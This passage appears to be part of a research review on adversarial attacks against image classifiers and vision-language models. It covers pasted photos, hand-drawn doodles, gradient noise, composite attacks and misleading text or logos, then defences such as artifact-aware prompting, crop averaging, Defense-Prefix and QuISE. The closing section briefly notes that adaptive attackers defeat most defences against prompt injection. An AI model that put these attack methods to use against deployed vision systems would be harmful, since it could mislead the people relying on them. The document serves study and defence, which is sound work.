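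This 6.9% is the share of pasted images that worked on at least 50% of pictures, not the chance that an attack works. If every pasted image had worked on 45% of pictures, the figure would have been zero. In 963 of the 5,000 pairs, or about 19%, at least one image reached 50%. If these strong images had been spread randomly across the pairs, about half the pairs would have had at least one. Instead, the 963 pairs had an average of 3.6 each, so some confusions are much easier to exploit than others.

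As a control, Casper and colleagues pasted in pieces cut from the centres of genuine pictures of the target class. They screened these as strictly as the searched images, and 10.4% reached a success rate of at least 50%. The searched images were about two-thirds as likely to reach that rate. Qraitem and colleagues report the reverse for text, where searched text worked better than the class name, but Casper and colleagues selected both sets of images they compared. The two results don't contradict each other, because the classifier, the task and the search all differ.

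The method had much less success with unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make ten kinds of clothing look like ten traffic-related classes, such as fire engine and street sign. Only one of 1,000 natural images worked on at least half the pictures, though 54% worked on at least one. The classifier was vulnerable, since the computed patches usually worked on more than half the pictures, but the search rarely found a natural image that worked as well.

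Artifacts have to work on pictures from every other class, including unrelated ones. But most of the artifact tasks have far fewer classes than ImageNet, and the attacker can use text to name the target directly. The SNAFUE results, like the carton watermarks, show that irrelevant content can mislead a model that wasn't trained on captions.

### Drawn strokes

A few thin black lines can also fool a classifier. Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, had a computer work out where to draw them and then asked people to copy the result by hand. The strokes were Bézier curves, smooth lines whose shape depends on a few control points. For each picture, the computer adjusted these points to reduce

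$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \log f_s\big(x \oplus t_k(v)\big) + A(v)$$

where $v$ is the set of strokes, $f_s$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and $A(v)$ is the share of the picture that the strokes cover. Each $t_k$ shifts or distorts the strokes at random to imitate an imprecise copy. The algorithm added the area term only after the strokes had first fooled the classifier, because trying to keep them small from the start often made the attack fail. Following the gradient of $L$ requires full access to the model, and each run took about half an hour on a data-centre graphics card.

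Nara and Matsui attacked two classifiers trained to recognise 101 kinds of object, using 400 correctly classified pictures for each. Twenty people aged 32 to 68 then redrew the successful doodles on the pictures, mostly in Microsoft Paint.

| Classifier | Strokes | Computer's version worked | Redrawn version worked | Share that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 of 400 | 52 of 64 | 81% |
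| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 of 400 | 208 of 247 | 84% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 of 400 | 35 of 53 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 of 400 | 131 of 171 | 77% |

Most doodles therefore still worked when copied imperfectly. The last column leaves out pictures where the computer's own doodle had failed to fool the classifier. Across all 400 pictures, redrawn doodles fooled ResNet-50 13% of the time with one stroke and 52% with three. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so these rates don't show how often an attacker could get a chosen class.

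Some doodles suggested simple rules for fooling the classifier. Three small circles on a helicopter made ResNet-50 classify it as an aeroplane, and one line across a wrench made it classify the wrench as an umbrella. Nara and Matsui drew similar marks on a few other pictures and also fooled the classifier, but they don't report how often such rules work. A rule that worked on most helicopters would resemble an artifact, because the attacker could reuse it without another half-hour of computation.

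Some doodles may work by hiding part of the object. On a picture of a crab, the strokes covered an area that the classifier had relied on. It then relied on one of the legs, which looks like an ant's, and predicted "ant". The masking check from the ICCV 2025 study couldn't easily separate the effect of hiding part of the object from the effect of the stroke itself, because a blank patch in the shape of a stroke would also add a stroke to the image.

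The doodles transferred poorly. A redrawn doodle made for one classifier fooled the other on at most 27% of the pictures that the other could otherwise recognise. Artifacts seem to transfer better, even though they have to produce a particular class. But they are larger than the doodles' thin strokes, and several of the models in the artifact tests share training data or an encoder.

### Which rates can be compared

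Comparisons are most reliable within a single study, where the pictures and the definition of success stay the same. The next table lists one such comparison for each attack and the main reason its result can't be ranked against the others.

| Attack | Access needed | Reported result | Can be compared with | Obstacle to other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single web artifact | Predicted labels | Up to 90% | The same artifact type on other models in the study | Best case; counts only pictures that pass the masking check |
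| Handwritten word (SCAM) | None | Accuracy falls by 26 points on average | Typed words and blank notes in the same photos | Only two possible answers |
| Class names matched to pictures | Embeddings from a CLIP model | 21% gain over random matching | Random matching of the same words and pictures | A gain, not a success rate; any wrong answer counts |
| Sticker for a household robot | None | 67.8% of 59 runs | No other attack in the table | Small, selected set of runs; a sequence of actions instead of one label |
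| Pasted photo (SNAFUE) | Gradients and inner activations | 6.9% of pasted images work on at least half the pictures | Pieces of the target class, at 10.4% | A share of pasted images, not of pictures |
| Doodle redrawn by hand | Gradients | 66% to 84% of successful doodles still work | The computer's version of the same doodle | Leaves out doodles that failed at first; any wrong answer counts |

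## Comparison with computed perturbations and composite attacks

Most research on fooling image classifiers studies changes that an algorithm computes from the model. Some are faint noise spread over the whole picture, and others are patches that are easy to see. Researchers have also built composite attacks, which apply several attack algorithms or image changes in sequence. As with a pair of artifacts, it is often unclear whether a composite attack works better because of the combination or just because it changes the picture more and runs for longer.

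### Noise under a size limit

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and co-workers introduced in 2014, computes noise in a single step. The gradient shows how a small change to each colour value in the picture would affect the model's error. FGSM moves every value by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases that error:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), \hat{c})\big)$$

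Here $L$ is the model's error on the correct class $\hat{c}$, and $\varepsilon$ is the size limit. A common limit for small images is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. An attacker who wants the model to predict a particular class instead changes the values to reduce the error on that class.

A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so tiny effects can add up. Suppose that moving any one value through its full range would change the correct class's lead by 0.001, up for some values and down for others. FGSM would lower the lead by

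$$150{,}528 \times \frac{8}{255} \times 0.001 \approx 4.7$$

which is more than the 4 that the pasted word removed in the earlier invented example. Noise of the same size with random signs would typically move the lead by only about 0.01, because its effects would mostly cancel. The attacker therefore needs the gradient, or a substitute for it, to choose the directions. Stronger methods take many small steps, recalculate the gradient each time and pull the picture back whenever it exceeds the limit.

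An optimised patch has no such size limit, but it changes only one region. An algorithm adjusts the patch over many pictures and positions until it tends to produce the target class wherever someone pastes it. Casper and colleagues used synthetic patches of this kind to guide their search for natural images.

| | Gradient noise | Optimised patch | Web artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual access | Model's weights | Model's weights | Predicted labels |
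| What a person sees | Almost nothing | A strange patch | An ordinary word or logo |
| Use on a new picture | Usually needs a new computation | Paste the same patch | Paste the same item |
| Source of the content | The model's gradients | The model's gradients | Existing web images |

The difference in access has exceptions. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two computed attacks, SparseEvo and EvoIBA, that need only the predicted label. They still have to query a model about each picture they alter, whereas an artifact needs no further queries once the search has found it.

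Noise that fools one model often fails on another. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Composite Adversarial Attacks* with three classifiers for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. When they computed noise on one model with their best single attack, the other models still classified 60% to 67% of the pictures correctly. All three had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures. The models in the artifact study were ordinary VLMs, so these figures don't show that artifacts transfer better than noise.

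### Are artifact attacks "fundamentally different"?

Qraitem and colleagues call artifact attacks "fundamentally different" from adversarial perturbations. The description fits what the attacker does, since one attacker computes a perturbation and the other picks an existing word or logo, but it is less clear that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

People can often explain why an artifact works. The word "retirement" has an obvious link with old age, and a red-and-white design resembles Japan's flag. Nobody can find such a link in the faint noise of a computed perturbation.

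But noise can also exploit real patterns in the data. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and co-workers added faint noise to pictures so that a classifier predicted a different class, relabelled each picture with that class, and trained a new classifier on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. So the noise must have contained patterns that help to predict the classes, although people don't notice them. A logo that often appeared beside a product in the training data helps a model in much the same way. Some artifacts, such as "BURG" for Frowning, are also as meaningless to people as noise.

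Casper and colleagues' results suggest that the two weaknesses only partly overlap. Some natural images caused the same errors as the computed patches they resembled. But with unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic objects, the patches usually worked on more than half the pictures, while the natural images almost never did. Those patches probably relied on patterns that are rare in natural images.

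A more direct test would compare the attacks inside one model. A researcher could use a word, a logo and gradient noise to push the same portraits towards "senior", then use the method of Dreyer and colleagues to record which components of CLIP's output change. If all three attacks mostly raise the same components, they share a cause despite being produced differently. If the noise mainly raises components that no word or logo affects, Qraitem and colleagues are right about the cause as well as the method.

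### Building an attack from several steps

In a composite attack, each step starts from the image that the previous step produced. But when two artifacts come from separate searches, neither search takes the other artifact into account.

Mao and colleagues used an evolutionary search to choose the steps. It starts with random sequences of attacks, recombines and alters the better ones, and repeats the process. Each sequence specifies which attacks to run, in what order, how strong to make them and how many steps to give each. The search tries to minimise

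$$-(\text{number of pictures misclassified}) + \alpha \sum_{i} t_i$$

where $t_i$ is the number of steps in attack $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the search penalises extra steps. It therefore rejects a long sequence that fools only a few more pictures than a short one.

The researchers describe a pool of 32 base attacks. Six limit the largest change to any colour value, six limit the overall size of the change, 19 have no fixed limit, and one does nothing. Each search used only one of the first three groups, plus the do-nothing option. In the two limited groups, the algorithm clipped or shrank the accumulated change after each attack to keep it within the total limit, so longer sequences couldn't gain an advantage by altering the picture more.

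The main tests used adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The next table gives the results for one of these models. Any wrong answer counts as a successful attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Best single attack | 900 | 50.12% |
| Three attacks run separately, keeping any success | 800 | 49.58% |
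| Searched sequence | 800 | 49.18% |
| AutoAttack, an existing combination of attacks | 4,850 | 49.25% |

The sequence beat the best single attack by 0.94 points with slightly fewer gradient evaluations. More than half of that gain came from running different attacks, since three separate attacks gained 0.54 points. Starting each attack from the previous one's output added at most the other 0.40. Across all seven models in this test, the sequence beat the best single attack by about one point on average.

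The winning sequence used only two attacks from the pool. It ran the strongest one twice, then a second that measures error differently. A poorly chosen sequence can be weaker than a single attack. The best of 100 random sequences left the model with 52.09% accuracy, about two percentage points more than the best single attack did. The 800 gradient evaluations don't include the search for the winning sequence, which took about three days on one graphics processor.

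Combining weak attacks can bring much larger gains. In one example, Mao and colleagues report a 26% higher error rate when they shifted or rotated the picture and then applied FGSM than when they kept whichever of the two attacks worked.

They also attacked two defended models that tell birds from bicycles, using 250 test pictures and attacks from the group without a fixed limit. Accuracy stayed at nearly 100% under each type of attack alone but fell to around zero under the composed attacks. This could happen if each change uses up part of the correct class's lead, as in the earlier example of added evidence. But the total change had no limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from combining attacks and how much from altering the pictures more. For this group on CIFAR-10, the search found one sequence that applied fog twice before adding computed noise.

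### Visible changes in a repeated sequence

In *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (2023), Sun, Yao and colleagues combined changes to hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast. These changes can be plainly visible but leave the subject recognisable. For each change, the algorithm follows the gradient to find the most damaging amount, such as the angle of rotation.

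An earlier method by Tsai and co-workers used each kind of change once. Sun and colleagues let the sequence repeat a change but divided that change's limit between the repetitions. For example, the picture may rotate by up to 10 degrees in either direction, so if rotation appears twice, each turn is limited to 5 degrees.

On ImageNet, extending a sequence from three changes to five by using saturation and rotation twice raised the success rate from 23.8% to 35.5%. A larger total rotation can't explain this gain, because two rotations of 5 degrees add up to no more than one of 10. The second rotation may help because the algorithm chooses its angle after the colours have changed. A longer sequence also gives the algorithm more chances to adjust the picture, so a fair comparison would give both sequences the same number of gradient steps.

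On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the new method succeeded on 49.1% of pictures and the earlier one on 35.5%. The new method was also faster and changed the pictures less on average. This is good evidence that the new sequences are better than the old ones, but both methods are composite attacks, so we can't tell from this result how either compares with the best single change.

### Blending attacks with learned weights

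Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DAASH*, blended attacks as well as running them in sequence. At each stage, ten attacks alter the same picture independently, and the algorithm takes a weighted average of the results, with the original picture as an eleventh option. This average is the starting point for the next stage. The algorithm learns the weights over 100 rounds of training by reducing

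$$1.3\, f_{\hat{c}}(x_a) + \big(1 - \text{SSIM}(x, x_a)\big)$$

where $f_{\hat{c}}(x_a)$ is the model's confidence in the correct class for the altered picture $x_a$. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures, and equals 1 if they are identical. The attack therefore tries to lower the model's confidence without making the picture look very different.

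The tests used seven adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar benchmark with 100 classes) and ImageNet, with 1,000 correctly classified pictures from each dataset. Any wrong answer counted as a success. On one CIFAR-100 model, DAASH succeeded on average 99.8% of the time, compared with 79.1% for AdvAD, another attack designed to keep the changes hard to see. These averages cover the model on its own and with each of four methods that clean up the picture first, such as JPEG compression.

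DAASH compares less favorably with the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), one of the ten attacks it combines. The next table shows success rates on the models alone and averages that include the clean-up methods. Cui, Wang and Salman are the models' lead developers.

| Model | CW, plain | DAASH, plain | CW, average | DAASH, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cui | 99.8% | 99.8% | 78.7% | 99.6% |
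| CIFAR-10, Wang | 98.9% | 98.9% | 76.4% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet, Salman | 98.5% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 97.0% |

On the plain models, combining ten attacks achieved almost nothing beyond what CW did alone. CW's images also stayed closer to the originals, by 1.2 to 2.3 points on an SSIM scale from 0 to 100. DAASH had an advantage only after the images were cleaned up. Nafi and colleagues explain that CW stops once the model gives a wrong answer, while DAASH keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, which helps the attack survive compression. They could test whether combining attacks matters by letting CW continue past the first wrong answer until its images were as distorted as DAASH's.

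Adding stages has the same problem. On the CIFAR-100 model, moving from one stage to two raised the average success rate from 51.9% to 99.5%, but SSIM fell from 98.5 to 94.6. Nafi and colleagues suggest that the second stage helps the attack escape poor solutions, but it may simply allow a larger change. They give no numerical limit on the final change and, unlike Mao and colleagues, don't describe a step that pulls the picture back towards the original.

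AutoAttack's results are another sign that the DAASH tests probably allowed larger changes than those in the paper by Mao and colleagues. In that paper, AutoAttack left most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with 41% to 60% accuracy at a limit of 8/255. In the DAASH tests, it fooled two newer models on about 78% of pictures, even though developers have kept improving such models.

The learned weights seem to help. They achieved higher success and better SSIM than the average of 100 random sets, and weights from one model worked almost as well on the others. This transfer differs from that of artifacts because an attacker who reuses the weights still needs the new model's gradients to produce each picture, whereas an artifact attacker can paste the same logo without computing anything.

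### Layers of transparent shapes

*Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) builds its noise from overlapping transparent shapes. For a circle, the algorithm sets seven numbers: two for position, one for radius, three for colour and one for transparency. It starts with random shapes, makes a random change and keeps the new version if the target class scores better against the others. It needs the model's class probabilities, but not its gradients. After drawing all the shapes, it clips the result so no colour value differs from the original by more than 0.05, or about 13 of 255 steps.

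The tests used three CIFAR-10 classifiers without defences. For each classifier, Williams and Li took 100 correctly classified pictures and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, with at most 10,000 queries per attempt. Unlike the composite attacks above, these attacks counted as successful only if the classifier predicted the chosen class. The ranges in the table cover the three classifiers.

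| Shape | Success with 5 | Success with more |
|---|---|---|
| Circles | 54% to 59% | 94% to 99% with 100 |
| Triangles | 73% to 81% | 90% to 96% with 35 |
| Rectangles | 75% to 83% | 89% to 96% with 35 |

Attacks with few shapes and attacks with many had the same size limit and query cap. With 100 circles, a successful attack took about 890 to 1,090 queries on average, compared with 1,140 to 1,220 with five. This is clear evidence that using more shapes made the attack stronger.

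The area the circles covered may explain much of the gain from adding more of them. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the circles had a maximum radius of about 5.3 pixels. Five of the largest circles can cover at most 44% of an image, while 100 can cover all of it. Triangles and rectangles, which had no such size limit, did much better than circles with five shapes and gained less from extra ones.

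Success eventually fell as the number of triangles or rectangles became very large, probably because the search had too many settings to adjust within 10,000 queries.

Results for the One Pixel Attack, which changes chosen pixels by any amount, show that extra items can add less than they would if they worked independently. In Williams and Li's tests on three models, one pixel succeeded on 4.1%, 9.6% and 4.7% of attempts, and five pixels on 13.3%, 26.7% and 17.8%. Five independent pixels would have succeeded on about 19%, 39% and 21%. Perhaps the same pictures were vulnerable to several of the pixels, or the larger search needed more queries.

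### Did the combination get a larger budget?

An attack's budget has at least three parts: how much it may change the picture, how much computation it uses on each picture, and how long someone searched for the method beforehand. Having more of any one of these can make a combination look better than a single attack.

| Method | Limit on the final change | Reported cost | Comparison with a single attack |
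|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 8/255 in the main test | 800 gradient evaluations, after a three-day search | Close to equal: the single attack used 900 |
| Sun and colleagues | A fixed range for each kind of change | Less time than the earlier composite method | Main comparison is with another composite attack |
| Nafi and colleagues | No numerical limit given | 100 rounds to learn the weights; no count of gradient evaluations | CW alone, without matching distortion or computation |
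| Williams and Li | 0.05 | At most 10,000 queries | Five shapes against more, with equal limits |

Mao and colleagues made the most carefully matched comparison and found one of the smallest gains. The best single attack was already strong and left little room for improvement, so this result doesn't show that combinations in general achieve little. However, the large gains elsewhere need matched tests before anyone can credit them to the combination.

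In their survey, Dong and colleagues find the same weakness across evolutionary attacks. Studies often vary the search method, the feedback from the model and the number of queries together, so it is hard to tell what the evolutionary search contributes. They call for benchmarks that compare methods with the same evaluation budget.

Its section on attacks follows the field from image noise to attacks that need only labels, then to malicious prompts and attacks on AI agents. It doesn't discuss the sequences of Mao and colleagues, those of Sun and colleagues, or Art-Attack, which suggests that composite image attacks have remained a side branch. (DAASH learns its weights with gradients, so a survey of evolutionary methods would have little reason to include it.)

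A fair test would give the single artifact the same total area as the pair and also choose it from 100 candidates, because picking the best of 100 pairs gives an attacker more chances of a high score than picking the best of ten words.

### What a 100% success rate means

Gradient attacks commonly achieve a perfect success rate on undefended models. The attacker can adjust every colour value, tailor the noise to each picture and keep going until the prediction changes. Nafi and colleagues left undefended models out of their tests because existing attacks break them easily. Even without gradients, Art-Attack achieved success rates of 94% to 99% on undefended models using 100 circles.

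A perfect success rate also means little without a limit on the size of the changes. Williams and Li ran AutoZOOM, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, on the same three classifiers. It reached the target class on every attempt, but none of its pictures met the 0.05 limit on changes to a colour value. The largest change averaged 0.41 to 0.43.

An attacker who adds an artifact has far fewer options than one who uses gradient noise. Even if the noise could only raise or lower each of a picture's 150,528 colour values by a fixed amount, there would be $2^{150{,}528}$ possible versions of every picture. An artifact search that tries 87,000 items in nine positions has 783,000 options, and the attacker uses the same choice on all the pictures. A 90% success rate for a single artifact is therefore more surprising than 100% for gradient noise.

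The near-perfect rates for artifact combinations show that, in some cases, an attacker can fool an ordinary VLM almost every time with existing words and logos, without knowing the model's weights or computing any noise. These rates don't establish that artifacts are stronger than computed noise.

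## Defences and what they leave open

Qraitem and colleagues tested one defence in the ICCV 2025 study, and it reduced their artifacts' success rates by at most 15%. Other researchers have built much stronger defences against misleading text, but have rarely tested them on logos.

### Describing the artifact in the prompt

The study's defence, artifact-aware prompting, tells the model what someone may have pasted onto the picture. It builds on *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), which found that more informative prompts help CLIP to separate a picture's content from added text. If a photo of a dog has "cat" pasted on it, for example, the prompt "a photo of a dog with cat written on it" fits better than "a photo of a dog". For models that compare pictures with class descriptions, Qraitem and colleagues propose these steps:

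1. An OCR program extracts any text, and a separate detector looks for logos and other symbols.
2. A captioning model describes each graphic in neutral words, such as "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol".
3. The defender adds the text or caption to the class descriptions. It has to go into all of them, because a defender who knew the correct class wouldn't need the model.
4. The model compares the picture with the longer descriptions and picks the best match.

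With LLaVA, the defender skips the separate detector and asks the model to describe any text or graphics in the picture as part of its answer.

The study reports a reduction of "up to 15% relative to standard prompts". This could mean 15% of the original success rate or 15 percentage points, and the text doesn't give the before-and-after rates needed to tell which. An artifact with a 90% success rate would fall to 76.5% on the first reading and 75% on the second, so it would remain a strong attack either way. The difference is larger for an artifact that starts at 40%, which would fall to 34% or 25%.

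Graphics without text showed the smallest reduction, and plain text was still the most effective type with the defence in place. If the 15% is in percentage points, the success rates for graphics without text also had less room to fall, because they started lower.

### Why naming the artifact can help

It may seem that a longer description helps just because it fits the picture better. But the artifact's description goes into every class description, so it could raise all the scores equally. Suppose it simply adds a vector $d$ to each class vector. Before any rescaling, the gap between the correct class $\hat{c}$ and the target $c^{*}$ is

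$$u \cdot (v_{\hat{c}} + d) - u \cdot (v_{c^{*}} + d) = u \cdot v_{\hat{c}} - u \cdot v_{c^{*}}$$

which is the same as without the description. Naming the artifact can therefore help only if it changes some class descriptions more than others.

Cosine similarity can have this effect because it divides by the length of each combined vector. If $d$ points in nearly the same direction as "senior", their sum is longer than the sum of $d$ and "young person", so the "senior" score is divided by a larger number. In the invented example below, all the vectors start with length 1, and the picture's similarity to the artifact's description is 0.30.

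| Description added to both classes | "Young person" | "Senior" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2400 | 0.2700 |
| Similarity of 0.9 to "senior" and 0.7 to "young person" | 0.2929 | 0.2924 |
| Similarity of 0.7 to both | 0.2929 | 0.3091 |

The description that resembles "senior" is just enough to restore the right answer, but the neutral one isn't. CLIP's text encoder may behave similarly, although it doesn't simply add vectors. The word "senors" adds little to a description that already contains "senior" and much more to one that contains "young person".

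This could explain why the defence works worst on wordless graphics. The supplement says that neutral captions remove any "loaded interpretation" of a symbol, but a caption that omits the symbol's associations may also do less to offset them. Qraitem and colleagues could test this by comparing two captions for the same artifact, "a red circle on white" and "a design like the Japanese flag".

### Cropping and masking logos

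In *SLANT*, the same researchers had tested two defences on pictures with up to four pasted logos. Neither requires retraining the model. One takes five crops of the picture (the corners and the centre), adds a mirror image of each, and averages the model's scores over all ten. The other uses the detector OWLv2 to find logos and covers them with a black mask.

Which one worked better depended on the task:

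| Task | Better defence | Effect on ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | Masking | Cropping made detectors miss more hateful memes even with no logos added |
| ImageNet | Cropping, in general | Not discussed |
| Adjectives for people, CLIP | About equal on average | Not discussed |
| Adjectives for people, LLaVA | Cropping | Not discussed |

Cropping probably hurt the meme detectors because it cut off words and symbols that they needed. An object in an ImageNet photo usually takes up less of the picture, so more of the crops can contain it whole. Which defence worked better also depended on the adjective, which the averages don't show. In one set of results, cropping worked much better for "selfish" and masking worked much better for "arrogant". Even with these defences, performance in some tests stayed well below its level without logos.

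Averaging over crops works best when most of them exclude the artifact. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 in a clean crop and trails by 2 in a crop with a logo. If one of the five crops contains a logo, the correct class still leads by 3.6 on average and the prediction stays correct. If each of the four corner crops contains a different logo, the correct class trails by 0.6 on average and the prediction changes.

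The crops may also be too large to exclude a logo. In the classic version of this method, each crop is a 224-pixel square from a 256-pixel picture, so even the crop from the opposite corner keeps part of any logo more than 32 pixels wide. An artifact at the top middle, the strongest position in the ICCV 2025 study, would appear whole in both top crops. *SLANT* didn't test this case because its logos were in the corners.

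### Changing how CLIP handles text

An older defence changes the class descriptions in the same way for every image. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, inserted an artificial word before each class name, for example between "a" and "dog" in "a photo of a dog". The word is a single learned vector, and the rest of CLIP stays unchanged.

To train it, they pasted wrong class names onto ImageNet-100 pictures and adjusted the vector to reduce

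$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + 3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The defence term is the usual classification error on the attacked pictures. The identity term measures how much the prefix changes the model's probabilities on the original pictures, so it discourages prefixes that alter what the class names mean. Every class gets the same prefix, so the prefix can only work by changing how the text encoder represents the name that follows, for much the same reason that a fixed $d$ can't change the ranking by itself.

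With the prefix, CLIP's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 44.2% on digitally attacked pictures and from 46.8% to 64.5% on photos of objects with misleading tags. On ten ordinary datasets, average accuracy fell from 61.6% to 60.9%. Among the individual results the paper highlights, accuracy fell most on car models, by 1.25 points. Cars carry badges with their names, so the prefix may have made CLIP ignore some useful text, though car models are hard to tell apart anyway.

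Other defences suppress the attention heads in the image encoder that respond to text, as in *Dyslexify* by Hufe and colleagues. The method in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found such heads in under a minute per model, using unlabelled pictures with added text. Suppressing them gave five CLIP models an average accuracy of 71.7% on Azuma and Matsui's photos of tagged objects, compared with 63.6% for the learned prefix. But in seven recent models that write answers, the method raised accuracy on attacked pictures by only 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points.

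The same researchers describe a more selective version in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026). It suppresses head $i$ on picture $x$ only if

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

where $\varphi_i(x)$ is the strength of the head's output, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation on text-free pictures, and $\theta$ is a threshold. This reduces the cost on ordinary pictures to almost nothing. However, a genuine street sign would probably exceed the threshold as easily as an attacker's word.

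### Replacing the text and checking the answer

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) designed a defence that needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial systems. They began by editing the misleading text in 600 attacked pictures. Two VLMs answered an average of 57.1% of the questions correctly with the original misleading text and 88.9% without it. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the text raised accuracy to only 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%.

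For each picture and question, *QuISE* works as follows:

1. The model reads the visible text, an OCR program locates it, and the model selects the parts that might influence its answer.
2. Image-editing software replaces each selected part with a word that the model judges irrelevant to both the question and the picture. A second edited copy uses different replacement words.
3. The model answers the question for both copies.
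4. If the answers are valid and agree, *QuISE* returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the model's answer to the original picture.

Deleting the text would be simpler, and in the main tests it was slightly more effective against attacks. But using two replacements provides a check. If the question is which town a road sign points to, two different false words on the sign may produce different answers, in which case the system goes back to the original picture.

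Lu and colleagues report two rates:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{errors caused by the attack that the defence corrects}}{\text{all errors caused by the attack}}$$

$$\text{harm} = \frac{\text{correct answers under attack that the defence makes wrong}}{\text{all correct answers under attack}}$$

An error counts as caused by the attack if the model answered correctly without the added text. The researchers compared *QuISE* with artifact-aware prompting on 8,558 pictures with misleading text, including the SCAM photos. The next table gives accuracy, with recovery and harm rates in brackets.

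| Model | No defence | Artifact-aware prompting | QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 46.8% | 52.0% (18.8%, 6.3%) | 78.0% (73.9%, 0.8%) |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8B | 43.8% | 46.2% (19.9%, 13.0%) | 73.3% (75.0%, 0.5%) |
| InternVL3.5, 8B | 33.2% | 45.2% (29.2%, 2.3%) | 63.4% (70.3%, 1.1%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% (18.8%, 7.0%) | 85.8% (67.9%, 0.8%) |

Even a fairly low harm rate can cancel out a defence's benefits when a model already resists most attacks. GPT-4.1-mini answered about 6,200 of the attacked pictures correctly. At a harm rate of 7.0%, artifact-aware prompting turned more than 400 of those correct answers into errors, more than the number of errors it corrected.

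More than half of the test pictures came from a set of self-generated attacks, which are written by a VLM. Prompting raised accuracy on these by at most 6.2 points, and it lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 4.0. It helped more on handwritten notes, raising InternVL3.5's accuracy from 78.7% to 89.4%. Perhaps models that inspect the text can dismiss a stray word but not a phrase written to support the wrong answer. These tests used only models that write answers, so they don't show how well longer class descriptions protect CLIP.

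### Three hard cases

A defence that works on a single misleading word may still fail on a logo without text, on two artifacts at once, or on a picture whose text is true and necessary for the answer. Researchers have measured only some of these cases:

| Defence | Logo without text | Two artifacts at once | True text that the answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact-aware prompting | Measured: smallest reduction | Inference | Measured on models that write answers |
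| Cropping | Measured only with logos of all kinds together | Measured with up to four logos | Measured on memes: more missed |
| Logo masking | Measured only with logos of all kinds together | Measured with up to four logos | Inference |
| Defense-Prefix | Inference | Inference | Inference |
| QuISE | Inference | Inference | Measured: about a fifth of the score lost on one model |

*QuISE* probably does not protect against wordless logos. Li and colleagues found that a VLM may read a brand name in such a logo, but *QuISE* edits text only where the OCR program has also located it, and otherwise keeps the original answer. Defense-Prefix was trained only on written class names. It might reduce the effect of an emblem that CLIP treats like a written name, but there is no reason to expect it to help with a red-and-white design that resembles a flag.

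If a picture contains both a word and a wordless logo, *QuISE* would replace only the word, which could still be enough to restore the correct prediction. In the earlier invented example, the word lowered the correct class's lead by 4 and the graphic lowered it by 3. If the lead starts at 5, the two together change the prediction, but removing the word leaves a lead of 2. If it starts at 2.5, the graphic alone changes the prediction, and both edited copies will probably give the same wrong answer. Artifact-aware prompting has a similar problem if its detector finds only one of the two items.

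*QuISE*'s low harm rate could mislead in the third case, because all the pictures behind that rate contained misleading text. Lu and colleagues also tested 1,000 questions about unattacked pictures that the model could answer only by reading. With *QuISE*, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5% of its usual score, compared with 40.5% when it used one edited copy and no agreement check. The check probably fails when the model makes the same guess without the real text, such as "stop" for any red sign. On about 9,000 recognition questions that required no reading, *QuISE* turned no correct answer into a wrong one.

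Lu and colleagues also tested artifact-aware prompting on the reading questions. They claim that their own defence beats it only at resisting attacks, which suggests that prompting preserved reading at least as well. A logo mask leaves ordinary text alone but would cover a manufacturer's genuine emblem on an aircraft. The learned prefix could have the same drawback here as on the car photos.

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) presents an image encoder that follows a written instruction to read or ignore the text in a picture. This helps only if someone knows in advance whether the text matters. A system that identifies countries from street photos has to read the real signs and ignore the pasted ones, so neither instruction would be right.

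### Attackers who know the defence

All these defences were tested against attacks prepared without the defence in mind. *Render Before Reading* (2026) warns that such tests can greatly overstate real protection, because a strong attacker who adapts gets past nearly all existing defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions that redirect an AI system).

Some researchers in neighbouring fields do test adaptive attackers. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attackers a defence's prompts and decision rules and up to ten rounds of queries, but its targets are AI agents that browse websites. *AVERT* (2026) gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence, but the attack uses faint pixel noise. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (2026) describes a defence tested on graphics, but it removes hidden logos during image editing and doesn't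 protect a classifier.

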